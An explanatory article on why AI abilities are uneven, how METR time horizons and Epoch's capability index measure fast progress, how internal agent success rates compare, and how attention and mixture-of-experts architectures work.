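# Why current AI systems are strong at some tasks and weak at others, and what makes them improve so fast

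## What does it mean to say that AI abilities are uneven?

People who work on artificial intelligence often describe the abilities of current systems as uneven, or "jagged". They mean that a system's strengths and weaknesses are very different from a person's, so how hard a task is for people is a poor guide to whether the system can do it. They are describing general-purpose systems built on large language models, such as Claude, GPT and Gemini. These systems learned from vast amounts of text and now also handle images, computer code and long tasks.

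Two results from November 2026 illustrate how uneven AI abilities are. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reported that he found it working with Claude, Anthropic's language model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. Volunteers checked it within a day. According to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean community blog, 2026), they confirmed that the formal statement is the right one, that the code compiles and proves exactly that statement, and that several independent proof checkers accept it. Alpöge spent months guiding the model, according to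 a Quanta Magazine report cited in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026), published a week earlier, contains 2,876 questions about pictures, such as how many eggs three trays can hold. None requires special knowledge, and the benchmark includes a question only if three people, working separately, all answered it correctly. Of the eight AI models tested, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was the best at counting. It solved 27.5% of the counting questions when given three tries at each and credited if any try was correct.

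Su and colleagues removed questions that the models had already mastered, so 27.5% is GPT-6 Astra's score on the harder questions that remained, not the rate at which it counts things correctly in everyday pictures. They also tested no Claude model, so the proof and the miscounting come from different systems. Still, the remaining questions were hard only for the models, and a person who could help prove the Riemann hypothesis could almost certainly count eggs.

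### How the systems work, in outline

A language model is a neural network, a very large calculation done in layers. Each layer transforms the numbers it receives and passes them to the next, and the last layer produces the result. The calculation depends on the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers that set how strongly one part of the network affects another. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had about 175 billion parameters.

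The network receives text as tokens, which are often words or pieces of words. Developers turn pictures into tokens too. Nearly all current models are transformers, a design that uses an operation called attention to combine information from each token with information from the tokens before it. The model uses the result to compute a probability for every token that might come next. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives the example of a sentence that breaks off after "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he". A good model will give "deserved" a high probability and "grapes" a very low one. To write, the model picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

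In pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, the model repeatedly guesses the next token in an enormous body of data. After each guess, a separate program adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct token more probable. The later stages are called post-training. Here the model learns to imitate good answers, and human raters choose between its responses to steer it towards the kind that people like. In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2025) dates the newest major stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, to 2025. In this stage, the model tries a task many times, and an automatic check, such as a suite of software tests, determines which attempts earn a reward.

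Reasoning models are models that have had a lot of this training, and they usually write out intermediate steps before they answer. An agent is a model that works in a loop. It runs a command or opens a file, gets the result, and continues until the job is done.

All of this takes compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. Open-weight models are those whose developers publish the parameters, so that anyone with enough hardware can run them. The best of them are slightly behind the best closed models. In the Arena ranking, where people choose between two models' answers, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) put the leading closed model at 1,503 points in March 2026 and the leading open one at 1,454. On the usual reading of such ratings, voters would prefer the closed model's answer about 57% of the time.

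Most other comparisons use benchmarks. A benchmark, such as *HumanSightBench*, is a fixed set of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers.

### From a jagged frontier to jagged intelligence

Researchers have known for decades that AI abilities are uneven. Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that high-level reasoning takes computers relatively little work and perception takes a great deal, which later writers called Moravec's paradox. The word "jagged" came into use for this unevenness in 2023, with a field experiment on management consultants.

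In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues studied 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. They first gave everyone a task without AI to measure each person's skill. Then they randomly assigned people to work without AI, with GPT-4 (OpenAI's best model at the time), or with GPT-4 and a short introduction on how to write prompts for it.

Some of the consultants had to develop a new shoe for a neglected market through 18 smaller tasks, from inventing product ideas to writing marketing copy. GPT-4 was good at these tasks. In the 2023 version of the study, consultants who had the model completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster, and graders rated their answers about 40% higher than those of the control group. The weaker half of the consultants gained most, improving on their own earlier scores by 43%, compared with 17% for the stronger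 half. The version published in *Organization Science* in March 2026 (Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, 2026) reports an average gain of 32% rather than 40%.

The other consultants got a business case that looked no harder. They had to work out which of a company's brands was most promising, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with its managers. A careful reading of the interviews led to a different answer from the one the spreadsheet seemed to give. Without AI, 84.5% of the consultants got it right. With GPT-4, 60% to 70% did, depending on whether they had also received the introduction, an average drop of 19 percentage points.

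The "jagged technological frontier" of the title is the boundary between tasks that AI does easily and tasks that are beyond it. It is jagged because tasks that seem equally difficult fall on different sides. The experiment shows little about where that boundary lies. It included only one task on the far side, which the researchers chose because they expected GPT-4 to get it wrong, and newer models replaced GPT-4 long ago. The finding about people is less dated. Many of the participants could not tell which side of the boundary their task was on, even though they were capable professionals working in their own field.

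The phrase that caught on, "jagged intelligence", came a year later. *Phrase* (O'Toole, 2026), a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, traces it to a post by Karpathy on July 25, 2024. Karpathy wanted a name for models that solved complex mathematics problems but gave the wrong answer when asked which is bigger, 9.11 or 9.9. The post, *Jagged Intelligence*, also mentions senseless moves at tic-tac-toe and an answer from GPT-4o that the letter "r" occurs twice in "barrier", when it occurs three times. Within minutes, Ethan Mollick, one of Dell'Acqua's co-authors, replied with a link to the study of consultants, and Karpathy acknowledged that he might have seen it.

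A "frontier" divides tasks and concerns someone deciding whether to hand over a piece of work, whereas "jagged intelligence" is a claim about the system itself. Karpathy later explained this claim by comparing building language models to summoning ghosts rather than growing animals. Survival in a group shaped the human brain, while training shapes a model to imitate text, collect rewards on mathematics puzzles and win the votes of human raters. He finds it unsurprising that such different pressures produce different strengths and weaknesses, and on this view human intelligence is also jagged, in its own way.

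The usual examples of uneven AI abilities keep changing. By 2025 the favourite was reading analogue clocks. Stanford HAI contrasted the gold-medal score of Google's Gemini Deep Think at the International Mathematical Olympiad with a clock-reading test on which the top model was right 50.1% of the time and people 90.1%. The next year the favourite was counting. Such examples show that some easy failures exist at any given time, but they cannot show whether one model is more uneven than another or whether the unevenness is shrinking.

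### Putting a number on it

For that one needs a measure, and Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, proposed one in January 2026. All of them work at Google DeepMind. The obstacle they had to get round is that raw scores have no common unit. Is 13 points in a mathematics contest better or worse than 41% on a set of visual puzzles? Their answer is to measure every score by the spread of human scores on the same task. Take the model's score *x*, the human average μ, and the human standard deviation σ, which is roughly how far a typical person lies from the average. Then compute

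z = (x − μ) / σ

A z-score of 1 means the model is one standard deviation above the average person, and −1 means it is one below. The scores are then clipped to between −3 and 3. Without these limits, one vastly superhuman skill would outweigh the rest of the profile, and a task that no human can do could produce an infinite score. Morris and colleagues admit that the upper limit is somewhat arbitrary and suggest tying it to a human level, such as the 99.9th percentile, which is a z-score of about 3.1.

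The jaggedness index *J* is the standard deviation of the clipped z-scores over all *N* tasks, where z̄ is their average:

J = √[ (1/N) · Σ (zᵢ − z̄)² ]

If a model is equally far above people on every task, or equally far below them, *J* is 0. With the limit at 3, *J* can be at most 3.

Morris and colleagues give an example using two of Google's models and two benchmarks. AIME 2025 is a 15-question American mathematics competition for strong school students. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples.

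| Model | Task | Human average | Human standard deviation | Model's score | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mathematics (AIME 2025) | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 1.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Visual reasoning (ARC-AGI-1) | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | −1.02 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Mathematics (AIME 2025) | 6.24 | 3.5 | 14.25 | 2.29 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Visual reasoning (ARC-AGI-1) | 64.2% | 22.8% | 75% | 0.47 |

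With only two tasks, the formula reduces to half the distance between the z-scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro's z-scores are −1.02 and 1.99, so *J* = 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro's are 0.47 and 2.29, so *J* = 0.91. The newer model is better at both tasks, and its abilities are more even because it gained more in visual reasoning than in mathematics. An average can hide a weak result. Gemini 2.5 Pro's mean z-score of 0.49 is well above the human average, but its result on the visual puzzles would place it in about the bottom 16% of people.

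Morris and colleagues say the two benchmarks only illustrate the method, so the drop from 1.50 to 0.91 should not be taken as a finding about AI in general. Part of the drop comes from the tests. Gemini 3 Pro scored 14.25 out of 15 in mathematics, which left it almost no room to improve there, so any further progress had to show up on the puzzles. A model with full marks on both tests would have z-scores of 2.50 and 1.57 and a *J* of 0.47, so it would still not count as smooth even though it could not score any higher. Morris and colleagues expect jaggedness to last, though they allow that it may be temporary and that a sufficiently advanced system could learn to overcome its own deficits.

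### What the number depends on

No person is equally good at everything, so Morris and colleagues use people in the aggregate as the baseline. A model is jagged only insofar as its peaks and valleys differ from those of people in general. An individual person would therefore also have a *J* above 0. If human scores on the two tests follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.5, fewer than one person in 300 would show a gap between the two scores as wide as Gemini 2.5 Pro's, but about one in 14 would show a gap as wide as Gemini 3 Pro's.

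People who are good at one thing are often good at similar things, but Mitchell argues in The Yale Review that this correlation does not hold for AI systems. Their abilities can be uneven even within a single task. *CountVideoBench* (2026) tests counting objects in short videos, and for 104 of its videos twenty people saw the same ten frames as the models. The people gave the exact number 90.8% of the time and the best models 26.9%. The people could look for as long as they liked, which may account for some of that difference, but the pattern of errors is harder to explain that way. People did somewhat worse as the number of objects rose, but their accuracy never fell below 74% for any number. Models did well at isolated numbers and very badly at neighbouring ones, which could not have been predicted from how hard each video was for people.

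*J* also depends on which humans provide the baseline. In the worked example, the mathematics baseline comes from people whom Morris and colleagues class as experts, and the puzzle baseline comes from ordinary adults. If ordinary adults took the mathematics contest too, most would score very low, and both models would probably reach the ceiling of 3. *J* would then be about 2.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 1.3 for Gemini 3 Pro, which still shows an improvement but at different values from those in the worked example.

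A scale based on human performance also can't measure improvement beyond its top score. A model that can contribute to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis gets the same 3 as one that is merely better than nearly everybody at contest problems. The same score also may not mean the same thing for a person and a model because, as Mitchell points out, tests made for people rely on the candidate not having memorised large parts of the internet.

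The choice of tasks can move the index even more. Suppose a profile has nine mathematics tests and one set of visual puzzles, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 1.99 on each of the nine and −1.02 on the puzzles, as before. Its *J* falls from 1.50 to 0.90, about the same as Gemini 3 Pro's in the original example, although the model hasn't changed. So we need some principle for choosing the tasks. Morris and colleagues consider the abilities that psychologists distinguish in people, such as memory and reasoning. These fall into a manageable ten to twenty categories, but they may leave out skills that have no human counterpart. Lists of practical skills are closer to what users care about, but much longer. One American database has 232 work activities, and a European one has some 14,000 skills. A third option is to choose the tasks people actually use AI for, but then the index drifts as the economy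 changes.

Measuring any list of abilities requires benchmarks, and benchmarks have flaws. Stanford HAI cites a review of nine widely used ones that found between 2% and 42% of the questions invalid. Karpathy complains that AI companies build training tasks close to whatever the popular benchmarks test, which improves models on those tasks in particular. A model with a high z-score may therefore be strong on the tasks tested but weaker on related ones. The scoring rule also matters, because a model that solves an easy question once may fail it on the next try. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) found this for 18 models.

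Finally, Morris and colleagues' index compares a model without tools to people without tools. In practice both have tools. A person can use a calculator for a long multiplication, and a model that would get the product wrong can write a line of code that gets it right. Morris and colleagues therefore suggest measuring whole systems too, with their tools and interfaces, and comparing the profile from benchmarks with the one that users experience. A user who writes poor instructions will find weaknesses that the benchmarks never recorded. Alpöge, working patiently for months with a proof checker, reached a level of performance that no test of the model alone would have recorded.

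## How fast are the systems improving, on tests and in real work?

Tracking progress over several years requires a scale that models won't soon max out, and neither ordinary benchmarks nor z-scores provide one. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, instead records how long each task takes a skilled person, then finds how long the tasks can get before a model starts to fail. The other widely used scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines many benchmarks into one number. Both show fast progress that became faster after 2024. AI companies have also begun to publish how often models finish work assigned by the companies' own staff, and those rates are much lower than one would expect from the tests.

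### How METR measures a time horizon

The task set METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, nearly all related to software, such as writing a function or training a small classifier. Each task comes with written instructions and a program that checks the result. METR times software engineers on the tasks, usually with about four attempts per task. It combines the times of the successful attempts using the geometric mean, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average does. If one engineer takes an hour and another takes four, the task's "human time" is two hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR could not get valid timings for 29% of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's figure instead.

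Next, each model attempts the tasks several times without human help. METR records only success or failure and ignores how long the model takes. Models succeed at most of the short tasks and few of the very long ones, and METR fits a smooth curve to the results:

ln[ p / (1 − p) ] = α − β · log₂(t)

*t* is the human time, *p* is the model's chance of success, and p / (1 − p) is the odds of success. A more capable model has a higher α. The slope β sets how much the odds fall each time the task doubles in length. The 50% time horizon is the *t* at which the model succeeds half the time. The odds are then 1, so the left side of the equation is zero and log₂(t) = α/β.

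METR also records the task length at which the curve crosses 80%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced the method, found that 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons. This ratio gives the curve's steepness. The odds of success are even at 50% and four to one at 80%, so making a task five times shorter multiplies the odds by four, and doubling its length cuts them by about 45%.

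A model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a person 40 hours. If its success rate falls with task length as steeply as those in the 2025 paper, it will succeed at 80% of tasks that take a person eight hours, 95% of those that take an hour and twenty minutes, and about 23% of those that take 160 hours. So a 40-hour horizon does not mean that the model can be trusted with a week's work, or that it works for a week.

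### From minutes to a working week

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 20, 2026), uses longer and more open-ended tasks, including some that call for judgment, at which the models were weaker than at coding. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information, the update found that the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months, almost twice as fast as the 2025 estimate. It also found that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

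If the horizon doubles every seven months, it grows by a factor of about 3.3 in a year (2^(12/7)), compared with about 10 if it doubles every 3.6 months (2^(12/3.6)). After two years, a one-hour horizon would have grown to 11 hours at the slower rate and to about 100 hours at the faster one.

Forecasters who knew the chart well expected shorter horizons. On January 14, 2026, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than about 40. By March, Cotra (2026) admitted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecast already looked much too conservative, because Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours only two and a half months after the previous record holder was released. The November result of a working week, or about 40 hours, is at the upper end of Cotra's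 range.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | Nguyen and Fithian |
| o3 | April 2025 | about 110 minutes | *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours | Cotra |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | Cotra |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a working week | Faisal |

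METR changed its tasks over this period, so the rows are not strictly comparable. Taken at face value, they show a 600-fold increase in about three and a half years, or a doubling about every four and a half months. This rate falls between the two published rates, as one would expect if progress sped up partway through.

### How solid the horizons are

The figures for the newest models are the least certain because METR has had few tasks long enough to challenge them. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the January expansion from 170 tasks to 228 raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Only five of those 31 had measured human completion times. When a model passes most of the tasks, little data remains for estimating the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%, so the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 hours to 66. Those limits are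 more than three and a half doublings apart, or about 13 months of progress at the current pace.

The statistical method matters too, though less. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake the organisation had made with regularization, a penalty that keeps fitted curves from becoming too extreme. Correcting it lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of older models by less. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or little more than a month of progress.

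The new tasks in the November update should help with the shortage. But Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes them as tasks "estimated" to take people far longer than the old ones, and an estimate is weaker evidence than a measured time. Kinniment and colleagues acknowledge the problem in the full title of their update, which adds that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

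METR's formula assumes that each doubling in the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, dropped that assumption and estimated the shape of the relationship from the data. Their model predicted results that weren't used to fit it better than METR's formula did. In their model, difficulty for AI hardly rises between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks, but elsewhere it rises almost steadily with each doubling. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

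This makes progress somewhat less impressive for the years when horizons were still measured in minutes. It changes little about more recent progress, because by 2025 the best models were past the flat stretch. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth either. METR's method does not use release dates to calculate horizons, so it does not force the results to follow an exponential. However, their data ends with Claude Mythos in May 2026, and it is still unknown whether the steady relationship holds for week-long tasks.

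### One score from many benchmarks

A time horizon depends on one collection of tasks, most of them about software. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, built its index to combine many benchmarks. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* explains that a benchmark can distinguish only between models that are neither too weak nor too strong for it. Models now improve so fast that they spend little time in that range, so no single benchmark stays useful long enough to show a long-run trend.

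Overlapping benchmarks can do it. Suppose an old model and a middling one both took an easy test, and the middling one and a new one both took a hard test. The middling model connects the two tests, so the old model and the new one can share a scale even though no single test is useful for both. The statistics come from item response theory, which researchers developed to compare people who have answered different exam questions. Every model gets an ability θ, and every question gets a difficulty *b* and a slope *a*, which reflects how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. In the version that Epoch used for a related mathematics index, the chance of a correct answer is

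P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

With *a* set to 1, a model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The chance is 73% if its ability is one unit above the difficulty, and 95% if it is three units above. A computer then searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known results. Epoch rescales the mathematics scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150, to make them comparable with the main index. Those two numbers are a convention, like 0 and 100 for the freezing and boiling points of water.

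On Epoch AI's index, which now covers more than fifty benchmarks, GPT-4 scored 122 in March 2023 and the current best model scores 174, according to Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data. Epoch AI calculates that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models arrived in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 that September. A rise of 14 points a year from there would have produced about 167 by December 2026, so 174 is somewhat ahead of that pace. The comparison is rough because the older scores predate November 4, 2026, when Epoch AI changed the statistical model behind the index.

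Small gaps between models' scores mean little. In spring 2025, o3 scored 147.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.6, but their 90% intervals overlapped. The index also gives each model a single ability score, so it cannot show the unevenness described in the first section. A model that excels at mathematics but trails in software may get the same score as one with the opposite profile.

### The change of pace in 2024

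The apparent acceleration from 6 points a year to 14 could be noise, because a curve fitted to past results can bend even when the underlying trend is straight. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) therefore tested whether an accelerating curve would have predicted later results better than a straight line. It used four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and one built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems.

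Epoch compared eight kinds of curve, from a single straight line, the slowest, to a hyperbola, the fastest, which reaches infinity on a particular date. It fitted each curve to only the earlier results and used it to predict the later ones, then added one more result and repeated the process to the end of the data. It had decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months. For the time horizon, Epoch used logarithms, which turn a constant doubling time into a straight line, so acceleration on that measure means the doubling time became shorter.

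In Epoch's study, progress had accelerated on three of the four measures. For those three, two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast. METR's doubling time fell from seven months to 3.6 months, a similar speedup of a little under twofold, though METR measured the newer figure seven months after Epoch's study.

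Two straight lines describe a single change of speed, not progress that gets faster every year. But several of the other accelerating curves also did well on individual measures, so Epoch could not settle on a precise growth rate. There are signs of a further change. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports a METR investigation, which found that progress at Anthropic, on the company's own version of the index, was about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before.

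It is hard to say exactly what the 2024 change consisted of, because within a few months developers began to use more reinforcement learning, use more compute on each answer, and train models to write out their reasoning. Epoch's division between reasoning models and others groups these changes together.

Only WeirdML showed no sign of acceleration, with a single straight line fitting its results best. One possible reason is that a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. Another is a lack of data, since WeirdML V2 has only about a year of results from before reasoning models. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where developers have worked hardest and a computer can check the answers. Epoch warns that progress on other kinds of task may not have sped up as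 much.

### Why "twice as fast" depends on the scale

A more basic objection to all such comparisons is that capability has no natural unit. A benchmark ranks models, but the size of the gap between two scores is hard to interpret. A model might go from 40% to 60% by learning one trick that works on many of the questions, while the last few points before 100% might require a large improvement in ability.

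The Epoch index doesn't remove this problem, because the spacing of its points depends on the formula that Epoch chose. A different formula would stretch some parts of the scale and squeeze others. Arena ratings do translate into a chance of winning, but only against other models. Time horizons are measured in hours of human work, but doubling the hours need not double the capability, and the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found is a case where it clearly doesn't.

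The indices are reliable when they show one model well ahead of another, but less so when they are used to claim that progress has doubled in speed. Counting every point below about 137 as 2.3 points would straighten the 2024 bend in Epoch's index without changing any model's rank.

That seems unlikely to explain the whole pattern, though. Epoch's index, the time horizon and the mathematics index use different units, so each would need its own adjustment at about the same date. A real change in how models were improving is a simpler explanation. The size of the change is still uncertain, as is how far it extends beyond programming and mathematics.

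### When the models do a company's own work

OpenAI has published the most about how its own staff use its models. According to its September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August the median member of its research organisation was using more than $600 of computation a day on coding agents, at the prices outside customers pay. In total, the agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every one that people worked.

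OpenAI used another AI agent to review the sessions, estimate how long each task would have taken a person, and judge whether the original agent had succeeded. OpenAI excluded cases where the outcome was unclear. Success rates generally rose between January and July for tasks of several different lengths, but a person had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. High-level planning was still a minimal share of what the agents produced.

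The sequel, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 18, 2026), reports that agents finished without help 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks that researchers gave them, up from 23% in March. Researchers still complained about the agents' code and analysis.

This is far below what METR's curve would suggest, since a model with a 40-hour horizon and a curve of the usual steepness should finish about 90% of three-hour tasks. Part of the gap comes from OpenAI's stricter standard, under which a task does not count as unaided if a researcher had to step in even once. METR's tasks are also tidier, with complete instructions and an automatic check, whereas a request from a colleague often relies on things nobody has written down. METR had noticed as early as 2025 that models did much worse on less structured, "messier" tasks.

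In a similar test by Epoch, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) compared six models' results on real tasks from the institute with the standard Epoch expects of an employee. None of the six met it, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's own index. The index ranks models against each other, so even the top-scoring model may still fall short of that standard.

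### Naam's argument that the charts mislead

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a computer has to be able to mark them, and that forecasts based on such benchmarks therefore greatly overestimate what AI can do in practice. To show by how much, he compares benchmark horizons with his own calculations from OpenAI's reports and from Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon, which describes the model and its tests.

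Naam estimates that the best models on September 1, 2026 should have had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's scale. He finds horizons of only about 12 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google, so the benchmark figure is 133 and 177 times as long. When he instead uses benchmark estimates for the same models that the staff were using, the ratios fall to 33 and 41. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts had implied.

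One of the critics' objections that Naam lists concerns the choice of index. He did not have METR measurements for these models, so he estimated their horizons from their scores on the Epoch index. The estimate of 26.7 hours for the 80% horizon looks too high. If 80% horizons are a fifth as long as 50% horizons, it implies a 50% horizon of more than 130 hours, or over three working weeks, while METR's November update puts recent models at about one week. An 80% horizon of around eight hours would be more consistent with that update, and the gap would then be about 40-fold for OpenAI and 53-fold for Google. Those ratios are close to Naam's like-for-like ones and still very large.

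Impossible tasks may explain more of the gap. Researchers sometimes ask for things no one could do, perhaps because the idea is wrong or a necessary file is missing. METR's tasks rarely have this problem, since most of their human times come from people who completed them. Even a modest share of impossible requests can greatly shorten an 80% horizon. If 15% of requests at every length are impossible, a model must succeed at 94% of the possible ones to succeed at 80% overall. That raises the required odds of success on possible requests from four to one to sixteen to one. On a curve as steep as METR's, the 80% horizon is then 25 times shorter than the model's 50% horizon on possible requests, instead of 5 times shorter. If 20% of requests are impossible, even a perfect model has no 80% horizon.

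Nobody outside the companies knows the real share. At 15%, it would account for a factor of five, reducing a 40-fold gap to eightfold. The 50% horizon is a fairer comparison and much less sensitive, since the same 15% would shorten it by only about a third. At OpenAI, an unaided success rate of 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks suggests a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. METR's figure of a working week is somewhat less than 20 times as long, which is a serious discrepancy but much smaller than the one in Naam's headline figures.

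Critics have also suggested that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam responds in part by complaining that Anthropic has not published data of the same detail and quality, so the internal figures so far cover only two companies.

Naam's claim about slow growth is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's figures. On a curve as steep as METR's, going from 23% to 46% on tasks of the same length requires a horizon about 3.4 times as long. If that took seven or eight months, the horizon doubled every four to four and a half months, which is close to METR's own rate. Both findings could be true, because agents can get much better at tasks that take a few hours while still failing a minority of short ones.

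Any such trend is hard to interpret because researchers change what they delegate. They may have learned which tasks the agents do well and handed over more of those, which would exaggerate the improvement. But OpenAI found in September that its researchers were delegating higher-level work than at the start of the year. If three-hour tasks were harder in the autumn than in the spring, the success rates understate how much the agents improved.

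## What has changed in the architecture of the models?

An agent that works on a coding task for hours may read and write hundreds of thousands of tokens, and it needs access to all of them until it finishes. In the original transformer of 2017, each new token takes more computation than the one before it. Most of the recent changes to the architecture reduce this computation, or the computation needed to run a very large network. This indirectly makes models better, because developers can use the savings for larger networks and longer reasoning. The basic design remains. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, a smaller network that processes each token separately.

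Nearly everything known about these changes comes from open-weight models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not disclose how many parameters their leading models have, how many of those work on each token, or which kinds of attention the models use. Google has said that some Gemini models are mixtures of experts, a design explained below, but not how large they are. Models with published designs can perform nearly as well as these leading models. On an independent index cited in codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, Claude Fable 5 scored 59.9 and Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, scored 57.1. The scores don't show whether the two have similar architectures, since the gap could also come from data or training.

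### How attention works, and why long texts are expensive

For every token, an attention layer computes three lists of numbers, or vectors: a query, a key and a value. The layer compares the token's query with the keys of other tokens to decide how much each of them matters, then mixes their values in those proportions. For a whole text at once, the formula is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax( QKᵀ / √d ) V

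Q, K and V are tables with one row per token, and *d* is the length of a query or key. QKᵀ contains a score for every pair of tokens. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing with *d*. The softmax then raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the total for its row, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. In a language model, each token uses only itself and the tokens before it.

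Take the sentence "The cup fell and it broke", and suppose that the model has reached "it". With invented scores and *d* = 4, the calculation might go like this:

| Token | Query of "it" · key | Divided by √4 | e to that power | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 4% |
| cup | 6 | 3 | 20.1 | 78% |
| fell | 2 | 1 | 2.7 | 11% |
| and | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 4% |
| it | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 4% |

The result for "it" consists mostly of the value of "cup". The layer adds this result to the vector for "it", so later layers receive a vector that carries information about the cup. Each layer performs this calculation many times in parallel with different learned numbers, and researchers call each calculation a head.

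"It" needed five comparisons and "broke" will need six. The whole sentence takes 1 + 2 + … + 6 = 21 comparisons, and a text of *n* tokens takes n(n + 1)/2. A twelve-word sentence takes 78, almost four times as many as the six-word sentence. A text of a million tokens takes about 500 billion in every head of every layer.

The work of attention grows with the square of the text's length, while the work in the rest of the network grows only in proportion to the length, so attention takes up most of the computation once the text is long enough. A hypothetical model might have 60 layers, 64 heads per layer, vectors of 128 numbers in each head, and 37 billion parameters that work on each token. Each of those parameters requires about two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition, for a total of 74 billion. Attention requires about 2 million operations for every earlier token (4 × 128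 × 64 × 60). The two amounts are equal at about 38,000 earlier tokens, roughly the length of a short book. At a million earlier tokens, attention requires 27 times as many operations as everything else.

### Mixture of experts

Most of a large model's parameters are in the feed-forward parts. In a "dense" model such as GPT-3, every token passes through all of them. A mixture of experts replaces each feed-forward network with many smaller ones, called experts, and adds a router, a small learned calculation that gives every expert a score for the current token. The layer runs only the experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs, weighted by score:

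output = E_shared(x) + Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(x), summed over the chosen experts

Here *x* is the token's vector, Eᵢ is an expert and gᵢ is its weight. Many designs include a shared expert, which processes every token.

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, made the design famous. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. It has almost four times as many parameters as GPT-3 but needs about a fifth of the computation per token. A dense model of the same size would need 18 times as much computation as DeepSeek-V3. All 671 billion parameters still have to be in memory, because the next token may need different experts. At one byte each, they take up 671 GB, spread over several specialised chips.

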